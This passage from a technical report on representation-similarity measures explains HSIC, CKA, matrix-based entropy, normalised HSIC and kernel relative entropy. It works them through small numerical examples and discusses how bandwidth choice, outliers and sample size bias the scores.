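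They also recommend splitting the data into two, three, four and so on up to ten equal parts, estimating the mutual information in each part, and plotting the average estimate against the number of parts. This check works for any estimator. If the points lie on a straight line, they advise extending it to the limit of unlimited data and reporting that value with an error bar. Otherwise, they advise reporting that the estimation failed. KSG applied to the copied input T = X would fail this check, because its estimate drops by a full bit every time the sample halves, so the points form a curve.

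## Kernel measures of dependence: HSIC, CKA and matrix-based entropy

Kernel measures quantify not mutual information but how well two Gram matrices for the same n inputs agree. They therefore need no density estimate and are finite for any dataset, even when the layer is deterministic.

Sanchez Giraldo, Rao and Principe (2012), in *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels*, describe the usual alternative to kernel measures as a "plug-in" approach. It fits a model of the distribution and puts it into the entropy formula, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the model. The drawback of kernel measures is that they often relate only loosely to information in bits.

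One small example illustrates all of these measures. It has four equally likely inputs, each labeled 1 or −1, and three representations with one unit each.

| Input | Label y | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| x₃ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| x₄ | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Each representation determines the label, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with y. B and C also separate all four inputs, so they carry 2 bits about the input, while A carries 1.

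### HSIC

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring statistical dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt norms*, introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. Let K be the Gram matrix of the representation and L the Gram matrix of the labels. The usual estimate is

HSIC(K,L) = tr(KHLH) / (n−1)²

H is the centring matrix, with 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Multiplying a table by H on both sides centres it. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For two symmetric tables, the trace of their product equals the sum of the products of matching entries. So we compute HSIC by centring both tables, multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by (n−1)². The score is high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one table are also similar in the other.

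With the linear kernel and a single unit, the entries are tᵢtⱼ and yᵢyⱼ. Every column in the example has a mean of zero, so the sum over all pairs factors into (Σ tᵢyᵢ)². For B this is (3 + 1 + 1 + 3)² = 64, and HSIC is 64/9 = 7.11. For A it is 16/9 = 1.78. For C the products are 2, −2, −1 and 1, which sum to zero, so HSIC is zero.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that linear HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every unit of one representation and every unit of the other. For two layers of 512 and 4,096 units, the sum has about 2.1 million terms.

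Other kernels apply the same idea to features computed from the activations. Every kernel is a dot product of two lists of features, which are infinitely long for the Gaussian kernel. HSIC sums the squared covariances between the features of one variable and those of the other, and the Gram matrices give this sum without computing the features explicitly. Equivalently, HSIC measures how far apart true pairs and mismatched pairs are in the kernel's feature space. The trained critics of the previous section compare the same two groups of pairs, but with a learned scoring function instead of a fixed kernel. The HSIC estimate approaches its population value at a rate of 1/√n.

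### What a score of zero means

If two variables are independent, their population HSIC is zero for any kernel. Whether a population HSIC of zero implies independence depends on how much information about a distribution the kernel's features capture.

A distribution's mean element is the average of a kernel's features over that distribution. Fukumizu, Gretton and colleagues, in *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence*, call a kernel characteristic if no two distributions share a mean element. If the product of the kernels for two variables is characteristic, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. Gaussian kernels satisfy this condition. With a linear kernel, the mean element is the ordinary mean, which many distributions share, so a linear HSIC of zero shows only that the variables have zero covariance.

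C determines the label, but its linear HSIC with y is zero because its mean activation is zero in both classes. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ = 1 on C, HSIC is 0.20.

Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation*, prove that a linear kernel is enough for labels if each class is coded as a one-hot vector (1 in the position for that class and 0 elsewhere), because the mean of these vectors gives the probability of every class. They therefore use a linear kernel for labels and Gaussian kernels for inputs and activations. A linear kernel also works for two classes coded as 1 and −1, for the same reason.

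In a finite sample, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is almost never exactly zero, even when the variables are independent. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2007) gives a test of whether a score is larger than chance would produce. A significant result shows that the variables are dependent, but not how strongly, because the score also depends on the kernel.

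### CKA

Linear HSIC grows with the activations. Multiplying B by 10 multiplies its score by 100, although nothing about its relation to the label has changed. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, removes this effect by dividing by each variable's HSIC with itself:

CKA(K,L) = HSIC(K,L) / √( HSIC(K,K) · HSIC(L,L) )

If we write out each centred table as one long list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 when one centred table is a multiple of the other. With a linear kernel, CKA is the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since the 1970s.

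For B, HSIC(K,K) is 400/9 and HSIC(L,L) is 16/9, so CKA is 7.11/√(44.4 × 1.78) = **0.8**. For A it is **1**, and for C it is **0**. With one unit and two classes, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the unit's activation and the class label, which equals the share of the unit's variance that lies between the classes. B's class means are 2 and −2, so the variance between classes is 4. Its activations differ from those means by 1, so the variance within classes is 1, and the share is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

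With a Gaussian kernel on the unit and σ = 1, CKA with y is 1 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.28 for C. The order is the same as for the linear kernel, but C no longer scores zero. The values depend on the bandwidth σ.

### Arrangement and information

Replacing B's values 3, 1, −1 and −3 with 2, −2, 1 and −1 gives C. This relabelling is invertible, so mutual information cannot distinguish B from C. Linear CKA with the label is 0.8 for B and 0 for C, because it depends on the activations' numerical values and how much they vary together with the label.

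Mutual information and CKA can even rank pairs of representations in opposite orders. A and B share 1 bit and have a linear CKA of 0.8. B and C share 2 bits, since each determines the other, but their CKA is only 0.18. Mutual information shows whether one representation can in principle be recovered from another, while CKA is more relevant to whether the same inputs are similar in both.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a comparison of networks *should* depend on arrangement. They prove that if a score stays the same when we apply any invertible linear map to a representation, it cannot distinguish between representations that have as many linearly independent units as there are inputs. For a convolutional layer with more units than the dataset has images, the score is then the same whatever the network has learned. Mutual information has the same problem, because it is unchanged by all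 these maps and by many nonlinear ones.

They also argue from how networks train. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching the activations changes what the next layer learns, but rotating them does not (provided the initial weights have no preferred direction). Networks trained from different random starts also develop similar directions of largest variance. These observations support using a measure that, like CKA, ignores rotations but is sensitive to stretching.

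Because of this emphasis on variance, linear CKA with the label can be low even when a layer contains full information about the label and a simple decoder can read it. Suppose a layer has two units. One is 10, −10, 10, −10 for the four inputs and is unrelated to the label, and the other is equal to y. A linear classifier can read the label perfectly from the second unit, and the layer's mutual information with y is 1 bit. But linear CKA with y is only 0.01, because nearly all the variance is in the first unit. Even among representations that separate the label, linear CKA does not measure how easy the label is to decode. A threshold at zero classifies all four inputs correctly from either A or B, but their CKA scores differ.

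### Matrix-based entropy

Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues took another route from the Gram matrix, which leads to quantities with the names and some of the rules of information theory. They first rescale the table so that its diagonal entries add up to one:

Aᵢⱼ = (1/n) · Kᵢⱼ / √(Kᵢᵢ Kⱼⱼ)

The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of this matrix are its variances along perpendicular directions in the kernel's feature space, measured without centring. None is negative and they add up to one, so, as *Robust and Fast Measure of Information via Low-rank Representation* (2022) points out, each lies between 0 and 1. They can therefore take the place of probabilities in Rényi's entropy, a family of entropies with a parameter α:

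S_α(A) = 1/(1−α) · log₂ Σ λᵢ^α

As α approaches 1, this becomes −Σ λᵢ log₂ λᵢ, which has the form of Shannon's entropy. Physicists call it von Neumann entropy, and *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) uses it under that name. If all n inputs are identical under the kernel, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If every two inputs have zero similarity, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the entropy is log₂ n, its maximum.

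With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, the eigenvalues for B are 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20, and the entropy is 1.98 bits, close to the Shannon value of 2. C also has four distinct values, but they form two close pairs (2 and 1, −2 and −1). Its eigenvalues are 0.42, 0.38, 0.11 and 0.08, and its entropy is 1.71 bits.

For two variables, the joint entropy comes from multiplying their tables entry by entry and rescaling the result to a trace of one. Two inputs then count as similar only if they are similar in *both* variables. The matrix-based "mutual information" follows the Shannon formula:

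I_α(A;B) = S_α(A) + S_α(B) − S_α(A,B)

In this formula, A and B stand for any two rescaled Gram matrices. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory* (Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2018) restates two inequalities that make the formula reasonable. For kernels without negative entries, the joint entropy is at least as large as either separate entropy and no larger than their sum. The formula therefore gives a value between zero and the smaller of the two entropies.

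*The Representation Jensen-Rényi Divergence* (Hoyos Osorio, Skean and colleagues, 2021) uses a label kernel that is 1 for inputs of the same class and 0 otherwise. The entry-by-entry product then sets every similarity between classes to 0. As α approaches 1, the mutual information becomes the entropy of the whole set minus the average entropy within a class. For C this is 1.707 − 0.993 = 0.714 bits. The close pairs in C contain inputs from different classes, so the whole set is less spread out than it would be if the two classes were well separated.

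| Score with y | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon mutual information (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Matrix-based mutual information, σ = 1, α → 1 (bits) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Matrix-based mutual information is measured in bits, but it is not an estimate of Shannon mutual information. *Information Theoretic Learning with Infinitely Divisible Kernels* (Sanchez Giraldo and Principe, 2013) calls its entropy an "entropy-like functional on positive definite matrices". This entropy is computed from a matrix of pairwise similarities between samples. With more data, it converges to a population value that depends on both the distribution and the kernel. The sampling error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the number of dimensions, but it is the error relative to this population value, not to the Shannon entropy.

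Matrix-based entropy is more closely connected to densities at α = 2, where it equals −log₂ of the average squared similarity between inputs. Up to a constant that depends on the bandwidth, this is the second-order Rényi entropy of the density obtained by placing a small Gaussian on every data point. It still differs from the Shannon entropy of the true density, because it uses a different definition of entropy and a smoothed density.

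Matrix-based mutual information can also rise where Shannon mutual information cannot. Suppose the layer after C maps 2 and −2 to 1, and maps 1 and −1 to −1, so its output is A. By the data processing inequality, this layer cannot add information about the label, and the Shannon value stays at 1 bit. The matrix-based score, with the same bandwidth, rises from 0.71 to 0.99. In small convolutional networks, Yu and colleagues found that their scores for information about the input mostly fell from layer to layer. The example suggests that this pattern depends on the networks and kernels, since the measure does not guarantee it.

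The entropy estimate also depends on how Yu and colleagues treat wide layers. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces its own map of activations. They compute a Gram matrix for each map and multiply these matrices entry by entry. If two images have a similarity of 0.9 in each of 30 maps, their joint similarity is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. With enough maps, almost every pair of images becomes dissimilar and the entropy approaches log₂ n, which is 7 bits for their batches of 128. A layer may then appear to hold more information simply because it has more filters, unless the bandwidth compensates.

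### Upper bounds from normalised HSIC

Kornblith and colleagues state plainly that HSIC is not an estimator of mutual information. Fukumizu and colleagues proposed a version with a much closer connection to it, normalised HSIC, which they call NOCCO. Its name invites confusion with CKA, which is also HSIC after a normalisation. CKA divides the total by a single number. Normalised HSIC instead rescales the kernel's features for each variable so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and only then adds up the squared covariances. A direction with little variance can therefore count as much as one with a lot. The estimate is

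tr(R_K R_L), where R_K = K̃ (K̃ + nεI)⁻¹

K̃ is the centred table, R_L is the same expression for the other variable, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the inverse stable.

Fukumizu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this measure equals

χ² = ∫∫ ( p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y)) − 1 )² p(x) p(y) dx dy

which statisticians call the mean square contingency and Sakamoto and Sato call chi-squared mutual information. The kernel has disappeared from the formula. Three conditions must hold. The joint distribution must have a density (or, for discrete variables, probabilities). The kernels' features must be rich enough to approximate any square-integrable function of the two variables, which Gaussian kernels satisfy. And the sum of squared covariances after rescaling must be finite.

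Under these conditions, chi-squared mutual information gives an upper bound on Shannon's, in nats:

I(X;Y) ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ χ²

In the example, the ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)) is 2 for every pair that occurs and 0 for every other pair. The squared difference from 1 is therefore always 1, so χ² = 1 for A, B and C. The bound is then ln 2 nats, or 1 bit. Rescaling the features has removed the differences in arrangement that CKA measures.

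The theorem's conditions are easy to meet for a representation and its label. With c classes, χ² lies between 0 and c − 1, and the upper limit corresponds to ln c nats, the entropy of c balanced classes. But the theorem generally does not apply to a deterministic layer and a continuous input. The input fixes the activation, so the pairs lie on a lower-dimensional surface and have no joint density. Sakamoto and Sato cite the theorem in an appendix to justify using normalised HSIC for the input too, although they also explain there that a deterministic layer has no ordinary conditional density. Their score still measures dependence, but it cannot estimate chi-squared mutual information, which is infinite here.

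At every layer where a Gaussian kernel keeps all n inputs distinct in both tables, tr(R_K R_L) approaches n − 1 as ε shrinks to zero. The corresponding bound, log₂(1 + n − 1), is log₂ n bits, the same uninformative constant as in the previous section. Any variation in a reported score between these layers therefore comes from how ε and the bandwidth weight small differences between inputs.

Normalised HSIC can be a sensitive test of dependence where the theorem applies. Fukumizu and colleagues generated pairs of independent variables and rotated them in the plane, which makes them dependent but leaves them uncorrelated. At a rotation of 4.5 degrees, with 200 points per dataset, ordinary HSIC with a common choice of bandwidth detected the dependence in 8 of 100 datasets. Another rule for choosing the bandwidth raised the number to 56. Nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information detected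 it in 38 to 57 datasets. Normalised HSIC detected it in 77 to 89, depending on ε and the bandwidth.

### Lower bounds from kernel relative entropy

Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Bach (2022), in *Information Theory with Kernel Methods*, defined a kernel version of this divergence. He represents a distribution p by a matrix Σ_p (infinite, in general), which holds the average products of the kernel's features, and defines

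D(Σ_p ‖ Σ_q) = tr[ Σ_p (log Σ_p − log Σ_q) ]

For a dataset, the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ_p are those of K/n, the same numbers that enter matrix-based entropy. Bach proves that, if every input has a similarity of 1 with itself, the kernel divergence never exceeds the ordinary one:

D(Σ_p ‖ Σ_q) ≤ D(p ‖ q)

Let p be the joint distribution and q the product of its marginals, and let the kernel for pairs be the product of the two kernels. The left-hand side then equals S(A) + S(B) − S(A,B), the matrix-based mutual information as α approaches 1. In that limit it is a lower bound on the Shannon mutual information of the same distribution, which is why none of the matrix-based scores in the table exceeds 1 bit.

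The bound can be exact only if distinct values have a similarity of zero, which is impossible for continuous variables with a continuous kernel. When the calculation uses a dataset, "the same distribution" means the dataset itself, treated as the whole population. The score is then at most log₂ n for the input and H(Y) for the label, which we already knew. For new inputs, the bound holds only up to sampling error, which for Bach's entropy estimator shrinks as 1/√n under certain conditions.

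Bach also bounds the gap between the two divergences for distributions with smooth, strictly positive densities on a d-dimensional torus (a cube whose opposite faces join). The gap is at most dσ²/16 times a constant that depends on how quickly the densities change, where σ is the width of his kernel. Recovering the ordinary divergence requires shrinking the width towards zero as the amount of data grows. This result does not cover the joint distribution of a continuous input and a deterministic layer, which has no such density. In that case the ordinary divergence is infinite, and a kernel score at a fixed bandwidth gives a finite lower bound on it.

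Ordinary HSIC has a weaker link of the same kind. Sakamoto and Sato say they know of no clear relationship between HSIC and mutual information, but combining two of Bach's inequalities gives one:

I(X;Y) ≥ ½ HSIC(X,Y) nats

This holds in the population for Gaussian kernels of any bandwidth and for the 0–1 kernel on labels. The bound is usually far too loose to be useful. For C with σ = 1, it guarantees only 0.04 bits when the true value is 1 bit.

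Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues (2005) introduced a related measure, the kernel mutual information, in *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence*. When the variables are close to independent, it is an upper bound on an estimate of mutual information from smoothed densities. It is a different quantity from the matrix-based mutual information, despite the similar name.

### Units, invariances and cost

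The table compares these measures with Shannon's mutual information. Shifting or rotating a representation changes none of them, so the fourth column lists only other transformations that leave the score the same.

| Measure | Unit and range | Zero in the population means | Also unchanged by | Time for n inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon mutual information | bits, 0 to ∞ | independence | any invertible map | depends on the estimator |
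| Linear HSIC | squared covariance, 0 to ∞ | no linear covariance | nothing further | n² |
| Gaussian HSIC | no unit, 0 to about 1 | independence | uniform scaling, if σ scales too | n² |
| Linear CKA | no unit, 0 to 1 | no linear covariance | uniform scaling | n² |
| Gaussian CKA | no unit, 0 to 1 | independence | uniform scaling, if σ scales too | n² |
| Normalised HSIC, Gaussian | no unit, 0 to c − 1 for c classes | independence | any invertible map, with unlimited data | n³ |
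| Matrix-based mutual information, Gaussian, α → 1 | bits, 0 to log₂ n | independence | uniform scaling, if σ scales too | n³ |

The times are orders of growth and exclude computing the Gram matrices. Computing each one takes time proportional to n² times the number of units. For 10,000 inputs, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries, or 800 megabytes at double precision, and finding its eigenvalues takes on the order of a trillion operations.

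Several methods reduce this computation. Linear HSIC and CKA can use the covariances between units instead of the Gram matrices, which is faster when the layers have fewer units than the dataset has inputs. Matrix-based entropy at α = 2 needs only the sum of the Gram matrix's squared entries, so it takes n² operations instead of n³. For other values of α, Bach suggests using m sampled columns of the matrix, which reduces the time to about m²n, and Hoyos Osorio and colleagues approximate the Gaussian kernel with a few hundred random features. Fukumizu and colleagues use a low-rank approximation for normalised HSIC. Yu and colleagues instead compute the exact scores on small batches, but this also lowers the log₂ n ceiling on matrix-based mutual information.

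## Choosing the kernel, the bandwidth and the number of samples

With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, CKA with the label was 0.66 for representation B and 0.28 for representation C. Other bandwidths can make these scores nearly equal or put them 0.8 apart. The number of inputs can matter just as much. Linear CKA between two unrelated layers can be 0.9 if the researcher uses too few inputs.

### From a tiny bandwidth to a huge one

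B's values on the four inputs are 3, 1, −1 and −3; C's are 2, −2, 1 and −1; and the labels are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The table gives the scores of B and C with the label at several bandwidths.

| σ | CKA, B | CKA, C | Matrix-based mutual information, B (bits) | Matrix-based mutual information, C (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
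| 2 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| σ → ∞ | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At σ = 0.25, the similarity between any two different inputs is close to zero, so the Gram matrix is nearly the identity. Every representation that keeps the inputs distinct ends up with this matrix, so B and C get the same scores. CKA with a two-class label becomes 1/√(n−1), which is 0.577 for four inputs and 0.01 for 10,000. Matrix-based mutual information with the label becomes 1 bit, the label's full entropy. CKA between two representations goes to 1 because both Gram matrices become the identity, so any two layers appear to be the same when the bandwidth is small enough.

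When the bandwidth σ is very large, exp(−d²/2σ²) is close to 1 − d²/2σ². Centring removes the 1 and turns the squared distances into the centred dot products of the linear kernel, divided by σ². CKA ignores this constant factor, so it returns to the linear values of 0.8 and 0. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) states that the difference from linear CKA shrinks as 1/σ². Matrix-based entropy does not use centring, so the entropy and the mutual information both fall to zero as all similarities approach 1. Tapia and Estévez (2020), in *On the Information Plane of Autoencoders*, give the same limits of log n for a tiny bandwidth and zero for a huge one when measuring the dependence between two continuous variables, such as an input and a layer.

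No value of σ in the table is the correct one. The scores also may not rise or fall steadily between the limits. For example, B's CKA rises to 0.86 near σ = 3, above its linear value, and then falls.

### The median heuristic

The most common rule sets σ to the median distance between the layer's activations for pairs of inputs. This rule assumes that the interesting differences are about as large as a typical distance. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call it a safe choice in many circumstances but note that little theory explains why.

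The rule is appealing partly because it adjusts to the width of a layer. If a layer has d independent units with unit variance, the squared distance between two inputs averages 2d. For 512 units, a typical distance is therefore 32. A bandwidth of 1, which worked for a single unit, would give two typical inputs a similarity of e⁻⁵¹², and the Gram matrix would be almost exactly the identity. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows more generally that the squared median distance is about twice the total variance of the data.

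Bandwidths that grow more slowly than √d also tend to give tests less power. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) describes experiments on detecting a difference between two means, where power was poor with a constant bandwidth and highest with bandwidths that grew at least as fast as √d. That is a different problem from measuring dependence, and a nearly linear kernel is best at detecting differences in means.

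The median pairwise distance can be too large a bandwidth when a layer sorts its inputs into tight clusters. With ten balanced classes, about 90% of pairs come from different classes, so the median is a distance between clusters. Two images of the same class then have a similarity close to 1, and structure within the class hardly affects the score.

Kornblith and colleagues used a fraction of the median instead, and tested how much the fraction matters. They trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. For each layer in one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often the two were in the same position. The last column of the table gives their results. The other columns apply the same fractions to B and C, whose median distances are 3 and 2.5.

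| Bandwidth | CKA with the label, B | CKA with the label, C | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × median | 0.58 | 0.52 | 80.6% |
| 0.4 × median | 0.72 | 0.28 | 99.1% |
| 0.8 × median | 0.86 | 0.13 | 99.3% |
| Linear kernel | 0.80 | 0 | 99.3% |

Kornblith and colleagues found that the Gaussian and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they mostly used the linear one, as did many later researchers. But their comparison only tested whether each kernel identified the most similar layer, and two kernels can both do that while giving very different scores.

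Outliers raise the bandwidth at which the Gaussian kernel starts to behave like the linear one. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* defines eccentricity as the ratio of the largest distance in the data to the median distance. The kernel becomes nearly linear when σ, measured in units of the median distance, reaches about this ratio. For B the ratio is 6/3 = 2, so the kernel is nearly linear from about σ = 6. If a few inputs lie at 50 times the median distance from the rest, the two kernels can give different results over a very wide range of bandwidths.

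### One bandwidth for all layers, or one for each

If B's activations were ten times larger, its CKA at σ = 1 would fall from 0.66 to 0.58, even though its relation to the label would be unchanged. If σ were set in proportion to the median distance, the score would stay the same. Setting σ this way for each layer therefore removes the effect of scale, whereas a single fixed σ can make differences in scale look like differences in information.

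Tapia and Estévez's study of autoencoders shows how much this can matter. An autoencoder passes its input through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, and then reconstructs it. Shujian Yu and José Príncipe had earlier found that autoencoders with a wide bottleneck first gained and then lost information about the input during training. This is odd because such a network reconstructs its input almost perfectly, which would be impossible if it had lost much of the information.

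That study had estimated matrix-based mutual information with the bandwidth

σ = γ n^(−1/(4+d))

where d is the number of units and γ is a constant found by trial. It is a simplified form of Silverman's rule, which statisticians use for estimating densities. In a wide layer, the factor with n hardly does anything. For 512 inputs and 784 dimensions it is 0.99, so the bandwidth is effectively just γ. It takes no account of the size of the activations or of the growth of distances with d. Wider layers and layers with larger activations therefore get higher scores.

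Tapia and Estévez divided each unit's activations by their standard deviation and multiplied the bandwidth by √d. They first tried both rules on correlated Gaussian variables with known mutual information, using 128 samples. With the old rule, the estimates for 100 dimensions were close to the maximum of log₂ 128 = 7 bits, and for 1,000 dimensions they were almost exactly 7 bits, whatever the true value was. The new rule's estimates were also inaccurate. They were above zero even for independent variables, but they rose and fell with the true mutual information.

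Tapia and Estévez then repeated the autoencoder experiment on MNIST with a bottleneck of 32 units. With the old rule, they reproduced the loss of information. One layer after the bottleneck also appeared to carry much more information about the input than the bottleneck itself, which the data processing inequality rules out. With the new rule, the loss disappeared and the violations of the inequality became smaller. The variance of most layers rose and then fell during training, at about the same time as the estimates made with the old rule. They suspect that the variance caused the apparent loss, but say that a causal analysis would be needed to establish this.

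The result is good evidence that a bandwidth rule can produce a trend by itself. It is weaker evidence for the new rule, because the researchers tried values of γ between 0.1 and 10 and chose the one that showed the dynamics best, though they say most values showed them. They knew here what the curves should look like, but people disagree about what to expect from a classifier, so choosing γ this way for one could easily favour one side.

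Silverman's rule also did poorly in *Kernel Parameter Estimation*, a set of research notes that compares HSIC scores for distributions with known mutual information. The notes recommend against the rule unless each feature gets its own bandwidth. They report that the median heuristic is fairly robust across sample sizes and dimensions.

### Kernels for convolutional layers

For a convolutional layer, Yu and colleagues multiplied the Gram matrices of the separate activation maps, which drives the similarities towards zero when there are many maps. Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, instead treated the layer's whole output as one vector and applied a single Gaussian kernel to it.

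They show that the two methods are equivalent if every map has the same bandwidth. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so multiplying the similarities gives the same result as adding the squared distances and applying a single kernel. The single kernel avoids multiplying hundreds of small numbers, which is numerically unstable. It also makes choosing σ for the whole layer more natural. In the earlier thirty-map example, increasing σ by a factor of √30 would raise the joint similarity from 0.04 back to 0.9.

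### Tuning the kernel to the labels

Wickstrøm and colleagues argue that a good Gram matrix should reveal the classes in the data. For each layer and each batch, they try between 50 and 300 bandwidths, from 0.1 to 10 times the mean distance between inputs. They keep the bandwidth whose Gram matrix aligns best with that of the labels, measured by CKA without the centring, and average it with earlier choices to keep it stable during training.

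This rule uses the labels to choose σ, and the resulting Gram matrix is then used to measure the layer's information about the same labels. This can give misleading results, as the example shows. For B, the alignment is highest near σ = 2, where the matrix-based mutual information is 0.84 bits. For C, whose classes are mixed together, the alignment is poor at intermediate bandwidths and highest at the two extremes, where it approaches 0.71. Within the search range, the smallest bandwidth has a slightly higher alignment than the largest, so the rule selects it, which gives 1 bit. The largest would have given almost zero bits. After tuning, C therefore scores higher than B, although B scores at least as high as C at every shared bandwidth in the first table.

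The two extremes can also tie with more than four inputs. For n inputs in c balanced classes, the uncentred alignment is √(c/n) for the identity matrix and 1/√c for a matrix of ones. Wickstrøm and colleagues used batches of 100 images from ten classes, for which both values are 0.32. The rule seems reasonable for a layer that already separates the classes, but it gives little basis for choosing a bandwidth for a layer that does not, such as an early layer or one in an untrained network.

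For the input, they used σ = 8 throughout, after finding that values between 4 and 12 gave consistent results. Their kernel, exp(−d²/σ²), omits the factor of 2 in the formula used here, so their σ = 8 corresponds to σ = 8/√2 ≈ 5.7 in this report.

### Learning a kernel that detects dependence

A researcher who only wants to know whether two variables are dependent can choose the kernel that makes the dependence easiest to detect. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Independence Testing*, Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2024) maximise HSIC divided by its standard deviation, rather than HSIC alone, because a kernel with a higher HSIC may also give estimates that vary more from sample to sample. They prove that, for large samples, this approximately maximises the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a dependence that exists.

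They tested the idea on two variables. One coordinate of the first and one coordinate of the second are dependent but uncorrelated, and all the other coordinates are noise. With four dimensions, a Gaussian kernel using the median heuristic detected the dependence reliably from a reasonably large sample, but it struggled with ten and fifteen dimensions. Optimising σ helped only a little, because a Gaussian kernel depends on the total distance between two points, and most of that distance comes from noise at any bandwidth. When they applied the kernel to the outputs of a trained network, which can learn to ignore the noise, they needed far fewer samples.

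The kernel has to be learned on one part of the data and the test run on another, since a flexible kernel could otherwise find a pattern in noise. Learned kernels are also unsuitable for ranking layers by HSIC. Each layer would have its own kernel, and a higher score might only mean that its kernel has a larger scale.

### Blocks in similarity maps

Researchers often compute CKA for every pair of layers in a network and show the results as a heatmap. In very deep or wide networks, these maps often contain a large bright square, which marks a run of consecutive layers with very similar representations. One could conclude that these layers do almost nothing.

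Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the squares to a small number of images. They studied residual networks (networks with skip connections) trained on CIFAR and on medical images. Inside a block, a single direction in activation space accounts for most of the variance. Most images have small values along it, but a few have values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These few images all had blue backgrounds in one network, but white backgrounds in an otherwise identical network with a different random start.

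When Nguyen and colleagues left the most dominant 10% of images out of the analysis, the block disappeared in all three training runs of a 164-layer network. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. Blocks also appeared with Gaussian and cosine kernels but were particularly strong with the linear kernel. Removing the dominant images eliminated them with every kernel.

A single input can dominate linear CKA. Suppose two layers of 100 units have unrelated activations for 1,000 inputs. Their linear CKA is about 0.09 (the reason it isn't zero is explained below). Multiplying the activations for one input by 30 in both layers raises linear CKA to about 0.97, because squared dot products give that input more weight than the other 999 together. With a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance, the outlier's similarity to the other inputs can only fall to zero, so it has little effect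 on CKA. A large enough group of outliers that resemble each other would still have a noticeable effect.

The blocks do reflect something real, since solid blue images produced even larger activations in the first network than the photographs did, and varying the colours of the training images weakened the blocks. But the blocks do not show that the layers treat most images alike. An easy way to check is to repeat the analysis without the inputs that have the largest activations.

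### Too few inputs

Suppose that each of two layers has p units, and that all activations are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The two layers are unrelated, so their CKA should be zero. In each Gram matrix, the dot product of an input with itself is about p. The dot product of two different inputs is positive or negative at random, with a typical size of √p. The off-diagonal entries of the two matrices don't agree on average, but the diagonal entries are large and positive in both. Adding up the squares gives about np² for the diagonal and n²p for the rest, so the expected linear CKA is roughly

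np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (n + p)

With 1,000 units, this is 0.91 for 100 inputs and 0.09 for 10,000 inputs. The first value is high for the same reason as with a tiny bandwidth. When a layer has many more units than there are inputs, even the linear Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for unequal widths, which simplifies to

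√( p₁/(p₁ + n + 1) · p₂/(p₂ + n + 1) )

With 100 inputs, a layer of 1,000 units would score 0.67 against an unrelated layer of 100 units and 0.95 against an unrelated layer of 10,000. A researcher looking for the layer most similar to a given one could therefore end up choosing the widest. The bias is usually smaller in real layers, because their units are correlated. It depends roughly on the number of directions over which the variance is spread, so a layer of 4,096 units with most of its variance in 50 directions behaves more like a layer of 50 units.

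Le Song and colleagues derived an HSIC estimate without this bias. It starts by setting the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero. If K₀ and L₀ are the results and **1** is a column of ones, the estimate is

HSIC₀(K,L) = 1/(n(n−3)) · [ tr(K₀L₀) + (**1**ᵀK₀**1**)(**1**ᵀL₀**1**)/((n−1)(n−2)) − 2·**1**ᵀK₀L₀**1**/(n−2) ]

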